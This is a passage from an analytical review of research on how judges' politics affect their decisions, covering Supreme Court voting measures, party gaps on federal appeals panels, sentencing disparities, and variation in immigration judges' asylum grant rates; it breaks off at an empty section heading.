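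Martin-Quinn scores are useful for identifying the middle justice or tracking how a justice's position changes over time. But the scores are calculated from votes, so using them to explain those same votes is circular, a problem Segal and Cover had avoided. The method finds the line that best separates the justices, and researchers then call that line ideology. If justices divided mainly over how strictly to read statutes, the method would still place them on a line. Cameron and Park think the scores probably reflect influences besides personal ideology.

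Comparisons across decades are also uncertain. If all nine justices moved to the right together while the cases changed, the votes might divide as before and the scores might hardly move.

### Precedents the justices opposed

Neither kind of score can show whether precedent restrains the justices. A justice who follows a precedent may be obeying it or may just agree with it. Spaeth and Segal (1999), in *Majority Rule or Minority Will*, tried to separate these motives by tracking justices who had dissented when the Court set a precedent, and so had shown that they disagreed with it. If precedent binds these justices, they should accept it when the same issue returns instead of continuing to vote against it.

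Spaeth and Segal found that dissenters stuck to their earlier preferences in roughly nine out of ten later votes. For example, after the Court upheld the death penalty in 1976, Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall continued to vote against it for the rest of their careers. Dissenters do sometimes give way. Justice Potter Stewart dissented in 1965 when the Court recognised a right of married couples to use contraception, but he accepted that decision as precedent in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973.

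*Attitudes About Attitudes*, a review of their 2002 book in the *Michigan Law Review*, says this result demonstrates that precedent did not keep the justices from voting their policy preferences. The test shows less than that. Brennan and Marshall believed that the Constitution itself forbade executions, so their persistence fits a strong legal conviction as well as a policy preference. The later cases are also atypical uses of precedent. Herbert Kritzer, another contributor to the symposium, argued that the Court tends to revisit an issue directly when it is least likely to uphold the earlier decision. The test leaves out precedents so secure that nobody challenges them, since these produce no votes to count.

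### Hard cases and unanimous decisions

The Court takes a case if four justices want to hear it, and it usually chooses questions on which the law is unclear. Lawyers, Guns & Money therefore finds it unsurprising that politics drives the votes, since statutes and precedents have already settled the easier disputes. Kritzer also accepts that the Court's cases are selected this way, and Segal and Spaeth do not claim that their model applies in full to lower courts. This selection does not undermine their finding about the Supreme Court, but it means that no one can use the finding to estimate how much ideology affects law in general.

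If the law is unclear in cases on which lower courts disagreed, it is also harder to explain why nine justices with different politics decide so many of them unanimously. Justice Neil Gorsuch, quoted in *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court* (Fritze, 2026), points out that they do so in about 40% of such cases.

Segal and Spaeth explain unanimous decisions by arguing that some cases are extreme enough to fall on the same side of every justice's dividing line. For example, even a very conservative justice might reject a particularly abusive search. Kritzer, who had looked at unanimous cases, found this hard to believe and suspected that legal factors accounted for the agreement. Segal and Spaeth replied that another factor might be involved, but that nobody had produced evidence of it.

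In June 2026, the Court unanimously held that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, barred the government from disarming a Texas man just because he frequently smoked marijuana. Liberal justices usually favour gun regulation, so their votes look like deference to law, but they might also have sympathised with a marijuana user. The attitudinal explanation of unanimity can fit almost any result unless researchers can place a case on the ideological line before they know the votes.

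Kritzer and Mark Richards found some evidence that law changes votes when they studied the Court's decisions on police searches before and after 1983–84. In those years, the Court told judges to consider all the circumstances when assessing the grounds for a search, and relaxed the rule against using unlawfully obtained evidence. Before these changes, a lower court's finding that the police had probable cause had no measurable effect on the justices' votes, but afterwards it made them significantly more likely to uphold the search.

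Segal and Spaeth countered that conservative justices had made the new rules, so conservative attitudes could explain both the rules and the later votes. They also suggested that the arrival of Justice Sandra Day O'Connor in 1981 might explain the change. But Kritzer had found similar differences when he looked only at justices who were on the Court in 1983–84. This weakens the case that new membership explains the change, although those justices' attitudes or the mix of cases could still have changed.

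Stefanie Lindquist reported another exception in the symposium. She and David Klein found that most conservative justices voted significantly more liberally than usual in cases where federal appeals courts had issued conflicting rulings. Many justices also seemed to respond to the lower courts' legal deliberations. Ideology still influenced their votes somewhat, so Lindquist concluded that researchers should ask when ideology matters most instead of whether ideology or law explains the votes.

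### Legal philosophy and strategic voting

A justice could also vote in an ideological pattern while sincerely trying to follow the law. Law & Liberty's *How Much Judicial Politicization is There?* argues that almost every mainstream political outlook has a coherent legal theory whose results its supporters like. On this view, politicians choose judges for political reasons, picking those who already hold the theory that suits them. The judges can apply that theory honestly, and their votes will still match the politicians' wishes.

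The editorials can't rule this out, because a paragraph that calls a nominee conservative may be describing a conservative way of reading the Constitution. Gillman argues that ideology can be part of good-faith legal judgment where the law leaves room for it. Segal and Spaeth doubt that such a theory explains anything, because no pattern of votes could contradict it if it claims only that judges have convinced themselves they are acting in good faith. Their objection is valid against the broadest version of the theory. A more specific version, such as the claim that a justice follows the original meaning of the text, does make predictions, because that meaning will sometimes support a result the justice dislikes.

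In the strategic model, justices still want to advance their own policies, but they also consider what other people will do. A justice might join an opinion more moderate than she would like in order to keep a majority together. James Spriggs argued in the symposium that the attitudinal model misses much of this bargaining because it covers only who won, while justices care most about the legal rule that an opinion lays down. Segal and Spaeth agreed that opinions are the core of the Court's policymaking, but they noted that studies had found the content of opinions to correlate closely with the votes. Their own tests found no sign that justices changed their votes for fear of Congress.

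Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch (2022), in *Politics from the Bench?*, looked for strategic voting by testing whether justices behave differently when their vote decides the case. In a 5–4 decision, each of the five majority votes is pivotal, because changing any one would change the winner. The four dissenting votes are not pivotal, and neither is any vote in a 6–3 decision. Close cases are often the most politically divisive, so ideology would seem to matter more in them even if casting the deciding vote had no effect on justices' behavior. Clark and colleagues therefore controlled for whether a bare majority had decided the case.

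Ideology still predicted pivotal votes more strongly than other votes. The difference appeared mainly when the vote also determined whether the decision would set a precedent, which requires a majority of the participating justices to sign a single opinion. In those cases, justices were also less likely to support the outcome while rejecting the majority's reasoning.

This finding fits poorly with the attitudinal model, in which a justice votes the same way whatever colleagues do. It fits equally poorly with the idea that justices merely apply a fixed legal philosophy, since the correct reading of a statute does not depend on how the other eight have voted. Clark and colleagues propose that justices balance their honest view of the law against their wish to shape future law, and that this wish grows stronger when their vote could decide the case. The evidence supports this explanation better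 than either of the other two, but it isn't conclusive, because pivotal votes aren't assigned at random and justices can change sides while draft opinions circulate.

### The 2024–25 and 2025–26 terms

The Court now has six conservative justices, all appointed by Republican presidents, and three liberal ones, all appointed by Democrats. Commentators often judge how political the Court is by counting the cases in which the six outvote the three. Truscott and Feldman (2025) compiled these figures for SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, in the *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, and Shapiro's *A Conservative Court, not a Trump Court* gives them for the following term.

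| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed opinions that were unanimous | 24 of 56 (43%) | 25 of 56 (45%) |
| All 6–3 decisions | 15% | 29% |
| 6–3 decisions with the three liberals dissenting | 9% | 23% |
| All decisions with the three liberals dissenting together | 15% | 24% |

In 2025–26, the share of unanimous decisions stayed close to the 2005–2024 average of 44.5%, but when the justices disagreed, they divided by ideology much more often. Ideological splits averaged 10% of cases between 2005 and 2024, according to SCOTUSblog figures reported in The Daily Beast's *Supreme Court Split Hits New High as Tensions Boil Over* (2026). In *Takeaways from a divisive Supreme Court term that expanded Trump's power*, Fritze (2026) counts 13 such splits among 58 cases in 2025–26 (22%), nearly the same as SCOTUSblog's share for that term.

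Since the 2022–23 term, the number of ideological splits has gone from five to 11, down to six and up to 13, according to the CNN report that KRDO carried and Fritze's later total. The same nine justices sat throughout, and they probably did not become twice as ideological in a year, so much of the change must come from the cases. Fritze notes that many of President Trump's most disputed policies did not reach the Court in earnest until autumn 2025, and that term also included cases on voting rights, campaign spending and transgender athletes.

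Other divisions cut across the two camps. In 2024–25, three or more conservatives dissented in 15% of cases, as often as the three liberals dissented together. In February 2026, three conservatives joined the three liberals to strike down Trump's global tariffs. Shapiro cites such rulings as evidence that the conservative majority follows a legal method rather than the president. They are evidence against simple loyalty to Trump, but weaker evidence against the attitudinal model, because a conservative may dislike tariffs on policy grounds.

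Justice Amy Coney Barrett objects that focusing on 6–3 decisions gives an inaccurate picture, because the Court decides far more cases unanimously. Fritze responds that the unanimous cases usually involve more technical questions with less reach. The justices therefore divide more often on the issues that matter most to the public than they do overall, so neither rate is a good estimate of the other.

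These percentages also leave out most emergency orders, in which the Court decides whether a law or policy may operate while a lawsuit continues. The Court usually issues them without oral argument and sometimes with little explanation. Fritze reports that the conservative and liberal wings have split more often on these orders than in argued cases, but gives no figure. *Introducing the Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack* (Davis, 2026) notes that emergency orders have received far less systematic attention than argued cases. Davis has been collecting data on applications going back to the 2000–01 term. Justices do not always disclose how they voted on an emergency application, so even a complete list of the orders would not show every vote.

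## How much does a judge's politics matter in the lower courts?

Few cases reach the Supreme Court. Federal district judges, who preside over trials and sentence offenders, have the last word in more than 99% of federal litigation, according to a figure quoted in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang, 2019). Appeals from most of their rulings go to one of twelve regional courts of appeals, known as circuits. Judges in these lower courts also divide along party lines, but less than Supreme Court justices do, and on some subjects hardly at all.

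### Forty years of studies combined

Newspapers rarely publish editorials about lower-court nominees, so researchers usually classify judges by party, which in federal courts often means the party of the appointing president. A 1999 meta-analysis combines 84 studies of American courts, covering more than 220,000 votes. It converts each result into a correlation between party and voting, then averages the correlations, giving more weight to studies with more votes. A positive correlation means that Democratic judges voted more liberally, for example by siding with criminal defendants, workers or government regulators. The average is 0.28, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in votes.

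| Court | Number of results | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | 2 | 0.64 |
| State supreme courts | 23 | 0.31 |
| Federal courts of appeals | 23 | 0.24 |
| Federal district courts | 16 | 0.10 |

The sizes of these averages depend heavily on the original researchers' methods. Simple comparisons of Democratic and Republican votes average 0.15, while results from regressions average 0.71. The meta-analysis favours the regressions that include unanimous cases, which average 0.62, and so credits party with 38% of the variation. This is hard to believe. The formula for converting a regression result is

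correlation = √(t² / (t² + df))

where t is the estimated effect of party divided by its standard error, and df (the degrees of freedom) is normally close to the number of votes. One regression study of the courts of appeals contributes a correlation of 0.83 from about 10,000 votes, which would require a t of about 147. Researchers usually treat a t of 2 as statistically significant. In the same courts, simple comparisons that include unanimous cases average only 0.12. The conversion probably went wrong for some regressions, so the simple comparisons are a safer guide.

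If two groups of judges cast similar numbers of votes, and those votes split fairly evenly between liberal and conservative, the correlation between party and vote roughly equals the gap between the groups' rates of liberal voting. A correlation of 0.12 therefore means that Democratic judges voted liberally about 12 percentage points more often than Republican judges.

Leaving out unanimous cases makes party look more important. For the courts of appeals, simple comparisons average 0.28 when researchers count only divided decisions. The one simple comparison for the Supreme Court, which covers divided decisions from 1954 to 1974, is almost identical. Part of the difference between the two levels may therefore arise because appeals judges seldom disagree openly. In a 1966 count, at least 84% of their decisions were unanimous. However, party was a poor guide to the Supreme Court justices of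 that period, since Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, had appointed two of the leading liberals.

In later research, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013) also tentatively conclude, in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, that ideology influences federal appeals judges significantly less than it influences Supreme Court justices. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The New Legal Realism*, cite a 2005 book by Epstein and Segal that reached a similar conclusion about presidents and their appointees.

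Epstein and colleagues also assessed appeals judges' ideology from their careers and statements before appointment. Some judges who had looked conservative voted liberally, and vice versa. The researchers think a commitment to following the law explains this better than a change in the judges' politics, which is plausible because appeals judges must obey the Supreme Court. But the same mismatch would appear if judges' careers and early statements were a poor guide to their views.

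### Party gaps on three-judge panels

Sunstein, Ellman and Schkade (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, studied 14,874 votes in 4,958 published decisions from courts that assign judges to panels at random. They mostly chose subjects on which they expected the political parties to disagree. In a discrimination case, for instance, they counted a vote as liberal if the judge would have given the plaintiff any relief.

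Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%. This 13-point gap is close to what the older simple comparisons imply, but it varies widely by subject.

| Subject | Republican appointees' liberal votes | Democratic appointees' liberal votes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action | 48% | 74% | 26 |
| Capital punishment | 20% | 42% | 22 |
| Abortion | 49% | 70% | 21 |
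| Industry challenges to environmental rules | 46% | 64% | 18 |
| Disability discrimination | 26% | 43% | 17 |
| Sex discrimination | 35% | 51% | 16 |
| Race discrimination at work | 35% | 41% | 6 |
| Limits on Congress's power over commerce | 95% | 99% | 4 |
| Criminal appeals | 33% | 36% | 3 |

The gaps between Republican and Democratic appointees were not statistically significant in race discrimination cases, criminal appeals, or claims that the government had taken private property without paying for it. Sunstein and colleagues had expected a gap in criminal appeals and took those cases from three circuits with a reputation for ideological splits.

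They suggest that in the subjects without a gap, precedent may be clear enough to settle the cases, or judges of both parties may agree on the principles. We can't tell which from the votes alone. Criminal appeals are also unusual because most defendants don't pay for them and so have little reason to drop a hopeless one. If most of these appeals are weak, judges will reject them whatever their politics. In the cases on Congress's power, judges of both parties upheld nearly every law, which left even less room for a gap.

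The 13-point average covers only published opinions. Sunstein and colleagues expect that the effect of party would be smaller if they had included unpublished opinions, which generally concern easier cases. They also point out that Republican and Democratic appointees agree more often than not, even in their sample. In the subjects where party mattered, the gap also varied by circuit, from under 8 points in three circuits, including the Fifth, which covers Texas, to 27 points in the Ninth, which covers California.

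### How colleagues change a judge's vote

A judge's vote also depends on who else is on the panel, which is called a panel effect. The next table averages results across the subjects in which Sunstein and colleagues found that party mattered.

| Judge's own appointment | Liberal votes with two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 30% | 35% | 44% |
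| Democratic | 45% | 51% | 63% |

A Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees voted almost exactly like a Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees. Across all the subjects, the colleagues' party made as much difference to a judge's vote (14 points) as the judge's own party. The attitudinal model, which explains votes by each judge's own ideology, does not account for this effect.

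The two influences combine to affect litigants' outcomes. Panels of three Republican appointees reached a liberal result in 34% of cases, compared with 61% for panels of three Democratic appointees.

One possible reason judges vote differently depending on their colleagues' politics is persuasion. A lone Democratic appointee hears two colleagues argue for the conservative side and nobody else argue for the liberal one, and may change her mind.

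She may also disagree but see little point in saying so. A dissent takes time to write and rarely changes the result, and it can annoy colleagues with whom she will work for years. Sunstein and colleagues report a belief among lawyers that appeals judges have an unspoken bargain to dissent only when they disagree strongly. A judge who goes along may get something in return, such as a more moderate opinion, but a count of votes would not reveal it.

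In abortion and capital punishment cases, judges' own party mattered a great deal, but their colleagues' party had little effect. Republican appointees supported abortion rights in 50% of their votes on all-Republican panels and in 53% when they sat with two Democratic appointees. Judges tend to have firm views on both subjects, so they may consider a dissent worth the trouble. This fits the idea that judges in other cases often keep quiet about milder disagreements. It doesn't rule out persuasion, though, because people with firm views are also harder to persuade.

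A third explanation, proposed by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller in 1998, is that a judge who sits with two appointees of the other party can act as a whistleblower. If the majority is about to ignore a precedent, she can threaten a dissent that exposes this to the Supreme Court or to the full appeals court, which can rehear the case. This could explain why judges vote differently when joined by a colleague they can outvote. Republican appointees sided with environmental regulators in 27% of their votes on all-Republican panels, against 50% when one Democratic appointee joined two of them. Sunstein and colleagues consider their own evidence for the whistleblower explanation indirect. A direct test would have to show that the majority gives way mainly when precedent is against it, and their data cover only how judges voted.

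They also suggest group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other. Three Republican appointees may hear many arguments for the conservative side and few against it. But Epstein and colleagues, whose data included a set from Sunstein's project, found no group polarization, though they did find that judges in the minority tend to go along with the majority.

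Majority voting can make panels look more polarized than individual judges, even when no judge has become more extreme. In the subjects where panels differed, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 34% of the time and Democratic appointees 50%. If each judge voted independently at these rates, the chance of at least two liberal votes out of three would be 3p² − 2p³, where p is the rate. This is 27% for three Republican appointees and 50% for three Democratic appointees, a gap of 23 points. The actual gap was 35 points, so Sunstein and colleagues conclude that majority voting alone cannot explain it.

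But as they acknowledge, these judges always vote alongside colleagues, so nobody knows how they would vote alone. If outvoted judges often go along with the majority, the recorded rates for the two parties' appointees will be closer together than their initial views were. Suppose that Republican appointees initially favour the liberal side in 36% of cases and Democratic appointees in 60%, and that an outvoted judge always joins the majority.

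| Panel | Liberal results if the outvoted judge gives in | Actual liberal results |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 30% | 29% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 41% | 36% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 53% | 49% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 65% | 64% |

The rates of 36% and 60% come from fitting the first and last rows, so only the middle rows test the idea, and the predictions there are 4 or 5 points too high. The example also leaves out that all three judges respond to the same evidence. Still, it reproduces most of the pattern without assuming any persuasion, whistleblowing or polarization. It even makes the majority appear to moderate, because when one of two Republican appointees agrees with the Democratic appointee, the other Republican appointee gives in.

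If judges on mixed panels persuade each other, they may correct mistakes. But if they merely avoid dissenting, they may disagree even when their ruling is unanimous, and the high rate of unanimity in the courts of appeals would be weak evidence of how often the law is clear.

### Race, sex and party in sentencing

District judges usually sit alone, so colleagues on a panel cannot influence their sentences. Cohen and Yang studied 546,916 federal defendants sentenced by about 1,400 judges between 1999 and 2015. The government's sentencing data omitted judges' names, so Cohen and Yang matched each case to a second set of records that named the judge. They then compared Republican and Democratic appointees within the same district court, where cases are generally assigned at random. Defendants' recorded characteristics were similar enough across judges to be consistent with random assignment.

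Republican appointees gave sentences 2.4 months longer on average than Democratic appointees, or 4% of the mean sentence of 59 months. Cohen and Yang mainly studied whether the gaps between groups of defendants also differed. They compared Black defendants with others who had the same type of offence and level of criminal history, adjusting for factors such as age and education. Democratic appointees gave Black defendants 4.6 months more than similar defendants who were not Black, and Republican appointees gave them 7.6 months more, a gap 3.0 months wider. Democratic appointees gave women about 12 months less than similar men, and Republican appointees gave them about 14 months less.

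These comparisons account for how harsh each judge is overall, so the differences do not just reflect Republican appointees being tougher on everyone. The differences also remained after Cohen and Yang accounted for the judge's own race, sex, length of service and experience as a prosecutor. An earlier study by Max Schanzenbach found that racial gaps did not depend on the share of Democratic appointees in a court. But courts can differ for local reasons unrelated to their judges, so comparing judges within the same court gives stronger evidence.

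The size of the racial difference depends on how researchers account for the seriousness of the offence. Federal sentencing guidelines give each offence a level from 1 to 43, based on facts such as the quantity of drugs. Comparing only defendants with the same final level reduces the difference from 3.0 months to 1.6. Cohen and Yang prefer the larger figure because judges help decide disputed facts, so the level may already reflect the judge's leanings. Black defendants received slightly higher levels, relative to other defendants, before Republican appointees.

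Random assignment does not exclude another possible explanation. Black defendants in the data had somewhat higher offence levels on average, and Republican appointees may increase sentences more steeply as offences become more serious, whatever the defendant's race. When Cohen and Yang split the cases by type of crime, the difference between the parties was 0.9 months for less serious crimes and 2.1 months for more serious ones. Both are below 3.0 months, which suggests that seriousness accounts for some but not all of the difference.

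*United States v. Booker* (2005) allowed a further test, because the Supreme Court's ruling made the guidelines advisory and so gave judges more discretion. If the difference came from judges' own preferences, it should have grown. It rose from 2.4 months in the years just before the ruling to 4.7 months in the years just after, though the evidence for an increase is only moderate (p = 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 8% of the time). The growth came from Democratic appointees narrowing their racial gap, not from Republican appointees widening theirs.

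The sample also contains too many serious cases. Only about half of all federal cases could be matched to a judge, and the sentence itself was one of the details used for matching, so cases without a prison term were often impossible to tell apart. The average sentence was 59 months in the sample but 47 months in the full data. Since the differences between the parties were larger for serious crimes, they are probably smaller across all federal sentences than in the headline figures.

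### Why party is a coarse measure

Classifying judges by the appointing president's party puts them all into two groups, although judges within each group differ. By custom, senators from the president's party also have considerable influence over who becomes a district judge in their state, so a Republican president may appoint a moderate to please a moderate senator.

Mistakes of this kind usually make ideology look less important than it is. Suppose liberal judges vote liberally in 60% of cases and conservative judges in 30%, a true gap of 30 points. If 80% of Democratic appointees are liberals and 20% are conservatives, they will vote liberally in 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54% of cases. If the proportions are reversed for Republican appointees, their rate will be 36%. A researcher who knows only the appointing party will find a gap of 18 points. Custom gives senators more say in choosing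 district judges than appeals judges, so this problem may explain part of why ideology appears to matter less in the district courts than in the courts of appeals.

Judicial Common Space scores estimate a judge's ideology using the ideological score of a home-state senator from the appointing president's party, or the president's own score if there is no such senator. *Comparing Circuits* uses them to test whether some courts of appeals are more liberal than others. The scores can distinguish between judges appointed by the same president, but they still measure the ideology of the politicians who chose the judge rather than the judge's own.

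Comparing judges by party can also exaggerate the role of ideology, because Democratic and Republican appointees differ in other ways. In Cohen and Yang's data, for example, 14.5% of Democratic appointees were Black, compared with 4.8% of Republican ones. Cohen and Yang could adjust for race, but no researcher can adjust for every difference in background. Although courts assign cases to judges at random, a judge's party isn't random, so a party gap shows that the two groups decide differently but doesn't prove that politics is the reason.

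Ambition is another possible influence, since lower-court judges, unlike Supreme Court justices, can hope for promotion. Davidson, Lera and Mahari (2026), in *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion*, followed 2,588 district judges from 1930 onwards, of whom 232 won promotion to a court of appeals. In a given year, the odds of promotion were about eight times as high if the sitting president belonged to the same party as the president who had first appointed the judge. Judges whom higher courts reversed more often were less likely to win promotion, but party mattered more.

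Davidson and colleagues also cite evidence that appeals judges with a realistic chance of joining the Supreme Court side with the federal government more often while a seat there is vacant, whereas other appeals judges do not. Some judges who vote in line with a president's politics may therefore be seeking promotion rather than expressing their own views.

Party may also have become a better indicator of a judge's views over time. The 1999 meta-analysis raises the possibility that recent presidents have chosen judges who share their views more closely, but it could not test this, because researchers began using regression widely in the same decades. More selective appointments could widen the gap between Republican and Democratic appointees even if individual judges relied on their politics no more than their predecessors did.

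## How much does an asylum claim depend on the judge?

Immigration judges usually decide cases alone, as district judges do, but they are lawyers in the Justice Department, not members of the federal judiciary. The Attorney General appoints them to the department's Executive Office for Immigration Review.

An asylum claim can reach an immigration judge in two ways, according to *Variation Exists in Outcomes of Applications Across Immigration Courts and Judges* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. People who apply on their own initiative make an "affirmative" claim, which an asylum officer at the Department of Homeland Security considers first. If the officer does not grant it and the applicant has no other right to stay, the claim goes to a judge, who considers it afresh. People whom the government is already trying to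 deport can make a "defensive" claim directly to the judge. In either case, a government lawyer can cross-examine the applicant.

The law gives these judges a lot of discretion. They may refuse asylum even to an applicant who qualifies. Many applicants have little evidence beyond their own testimony, and one judge may accept credible testimony alone where another demands supporting documents.

### One nationality in one court

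*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges between January 2000 and August 2004. It left out claims that ended without a ruling and concentrated on applicants from fifteen countries that produce many successful claims.

Grant rates differed widely between courts. Chinese applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando. But the two cities might attract different kinds of applicants, so Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues also compared judges within the same court, where administrators assign nearly all cases without regard to their merits. They limited each comparison to applicants of one nationality and to judges who had decided at least 50 claims from that nationality.

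| Court and applicants | Strictest judge's grant rate | Court average | Most generous judge's grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombian | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| New York, Albanian | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indian | 3% | 52% | 84% |

Luck cannot explain gaps this wide. The two Los Angeles judges decided 117 and 118 claims from Chinese applicants, so the 72-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 9 points. If the two Miami judges received similar claims, they would disagree on at least 83% of them.

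The table shows only the extremes. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also counted outliers, which they defined as judges whose grant rate was more than 50% above or below the court average. Half of the Miami judges in the Colombian comparison were outliers, as were 45% of the Los Angeles judges in the Chinese one.

This standard depends heavily on the court's average. Across all fifteen nationalities, Miami judges granted 23% of claims, so a judge who granted 38% counted as an outlier. For Albanian claims in New York, where the average was 67%, a judge could have granted every claim without being an outlier. The standard is therefore a poor way to compare courts. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also caution that an outlier may be the judge deciding correctly.

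### Later figures

GAO's *U.S. Asylum System* (2008) found that affirmative applicants were 12 times more likely to win asylum in San Francisco's immigration court than in Atlanta's, even after accounting for nine factors, including nationality and whether the applicant had a lawyer.

GAO's 2016 report used a statistical model to estimate the chance that an applicant with average characteristics would be granted asylum by different judges. For affirmative claims decided between May 2007 and September 2014, that chance ranged from 13% before a strict judge to 60% before a lenient one. For defensive claims, it ranged from 11% to 68%. GAO could not adjust for the merits of each claim because the courts' database does not record them.

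These ranges cover the middle 95% of judges, so they are much wider than the gap between two typical judges. If judges' leniency follows a bell curve on the model's scale, a range of 13% to 60% implies that two judges chosen at random would differ by about 14 percentage points on average. That is a large difference for the applicant, but it is less than a third of the 47-point range GAO reported.

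*Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), from the TRAC research centre at Syracuse University, compares the strictest and most generous judges in each court over the six years to September 2024. Judges' denial rates ranged from 1% to 92% in San Francisco and from 3% to 93% in New York. The figures end before President Trump returned to office in 2025, so they don't describe the courts as they are now.

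The range between a court's most and least lenient judges tends to widen as the court hires more judges, because a larger group is more likely to include someone extreme. In TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* (2016), New York had 31 judges with enough decisions to count and a range of 57 points. By 2024 it had 79 such judges and a range of 89 points. If leniency followed a bell curve whose spread had not changed, the extra judges would have widened the range by only about 18%. It widened by 57%, so either the judges or the mix of cases each heard must also have changed. TRAC notes that more judges now have specialised dockets, which makes their caseloads harder to compare.

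Judges who have served on more than one court give some idea of how much the caseload matters. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, which covers 2016 to 2021, found 61 of them. The median difference between a judge's highest and lowest denial rates was only about 9 percentage points, so most of these judges were about as strict in one court as in another. But one judge denied 14% of claims in San Francisco and almost 95% after moving to Cleveland, which suggests that the applicants or the local precedents were very different.

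### The case against "roulette"

Auerbach and Sobel argue that earlier researchers greatly exaggerated the inconsistency of the immigration courts. They say the gap between a court's two most extreme judges is a poor guide to its typical judges, and that a difference in grant rates does not measure how often judges would disagree. They studied only affirmative claims, which start before a judge is assigned. Their data cover claims filed between May 2007 and September 2014 in the sixteen busiest courts. For 92,218 of these claims, they could compare the assigned judge with another who might have received the case.

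In Los Angeles, the two judges' estimated chances of granting a claim differed by an average of only 5.8 percentage points. The average was 21 points in New York, which handled about a third of all cases. Auerbach and Sobel attribute much of New York's disparity to six outliers among its twenty busiest judges. The Justice Department had reached a similar conclusion about the whole country after a 2006 review, which according to TRAC blamed "a relatively small number of judges".

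Their estimate of agreement depends on alpha, their assumption about how much unrecorded facts add to agreement compared with recorded ones.

| Assumption | Estimated agreement across the sixteen courts |
|---|---|
| Lowest figure consistent with the estimated grant rates | 62.7% |
| Unrecorded facts add no agreement | 73% |
| They add as much as the recorded facts (the preferred assumption) | 78.2% |
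| They add three times as much | 85.9% |
| Highest figure consistent with the estimated grant rates | 88.4% |

Auerbach and Sobel illustrate their preferred figure of 78.2% by imagining a case that could go to any of eight judges, seven of whom would decide it the same way. Two judges drawn at random would agree 75% of the time. On this evidence, Auerbach and Sobel reject the "blanket condemnation" of immigration judges as partial and unprofessional.

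Their results also show that courts with similar grant rates can differ greatly in how much their judges agree. Chicago granted 30% of claims and Washington 34%, but under the preferred assumption, agreement was about 68% in Chicago and 95% in Washington.

Still, agreement of 78.2% means that more than one claim in five, or about 20,000 of the 92,218, would have ended differently before another eligible judge. New York's problems also went beyond the six outliers. Most of the other busy judges there differed from a randomly chosen colleague by about 18 points on an average case, although some of those colleagues were outliers. The disparity was more than limited, at least in New York, although "roulette" exaggerates it.

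### Claims that end without a ruling

Auerbach and Sobel counted claims that ended without a ruling as not granted, and the estimates of agreement also depend on that choice. In their data, judges granted 29.6% of claims and denied 10.3%. Applicants abandoned 6.4% and withdrew 17.5%, and the other 36.2% closed for other reasons.

Many of the closures had little to do with the merits of the claim. From 2011, the Department of Homeland Security told its lawyers to focus on higher-priority deportations. The lawyers could then agree to "administrative closure", in which the judge takes a case off the active calendar without deciding it. Officials told GAO that this policy was a key reason for the sharp rise in these closures among defensive claims.

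Because such closures count as agreement, they can hide disagreement about the claims that judges decide. Suppose two judges could each receive the same 100 claims. Sixty would close without a ruling whichever judge received them, and the judges would disagree on 12 of the other 40. They would agree on 88% of all the claims, almost exactly the highest figure in the table, but on only 70% of the claims they decided.

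It would be better to treat grants, denials and closures as three separate outcomes. Combining denials with closures can only raise measured agreement, because a claim that one judge would deny and another would close then counts as an agreement. Leaving out the unresolved claims, as Ramji-Nogales and colleagues did, is also unsatisfactory, since applicants may withdraw because they drew a strict judge.

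If every judge decided at random in the proportions above, two judges would agree on 46% of claims when the three outcomes are counted separately and 58% when two of them are combined, an increase of 12 percentage points. The increase would be smaller if judges tended to deny the same claims. The difference between denial and administrative closure matters to applicants because a denial can lead to deportation, whereas closure leaves the case unresolved.

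Counting closures as claims not granted probably hides a lot of disagreement among judges in Los Angeles. GAO, which also counts unresolved claims this way, found that judges there granted between 0% and 31% of affirmative claims. TRAC counts only grants and denials, and its grant rates for the same court range from 3% to 78%. In New York, the range is about equally wide with either method (60 points for GAO and 57 for TRAC). The comparison is imperfect because TRAC's figures include defensive claims and extend to 2016.

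The low grant rate in Los Angeles, 8.8% according to Auerbach and Sobel, also raises agreement there. Two judges who each granted that share of claims by lottery would agree 84% of the time. Across all sixteen courts, such lotteries would produce 67.5% agreement, not far below the preferred estimate of 78.2%. The judges therefore achieve about a third of the possible improvement over chance: (78.2 − 67.5) / (100 − 67.5) = 0.33. Auerbach and Sobel reject this measure, known as Cohen's kappa, but it is useful to an applicant because it shows how much more consistent the system is than a lottery.

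### Does the model let judges differ enough?

Any estimate of how a second judge would have decided a case depends on how much the statistical model allows judges to differ. Auerbach and Sobel's model includes each judge's identity as well as recorded traits, such as sex and previous jobs. With those traits alone, a model would make the same prediction for two men with the same career. Their model can also let one judge respond to nationality or language differently from another.

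But the model does so cautiously, adding up 200 small decision trees and limiting the influence of each to avoid fitting patterns that are due to chance. In New York, where judges averaged more than 300 cases each, large differences between judges remain. In San Francisco, judges averaged only 76 cases, so if one was generous to one nationality and harsh to another, the model might have too few cases to detect it.

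Auerbach and Sobel report similar results from three other models. Two of these use a single number for each judge's overall leniency, so they can't detect pattern noise. The third resembles the main model and is conservative in the same way. The similar results are therefore only weak evidence that pattern noise is small.

However, caution can also make agreement appear lower than it is, because the model pulls its estimates towards a 50% chance of asylum, where judges look least predictable.

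### Judges' backgrounds

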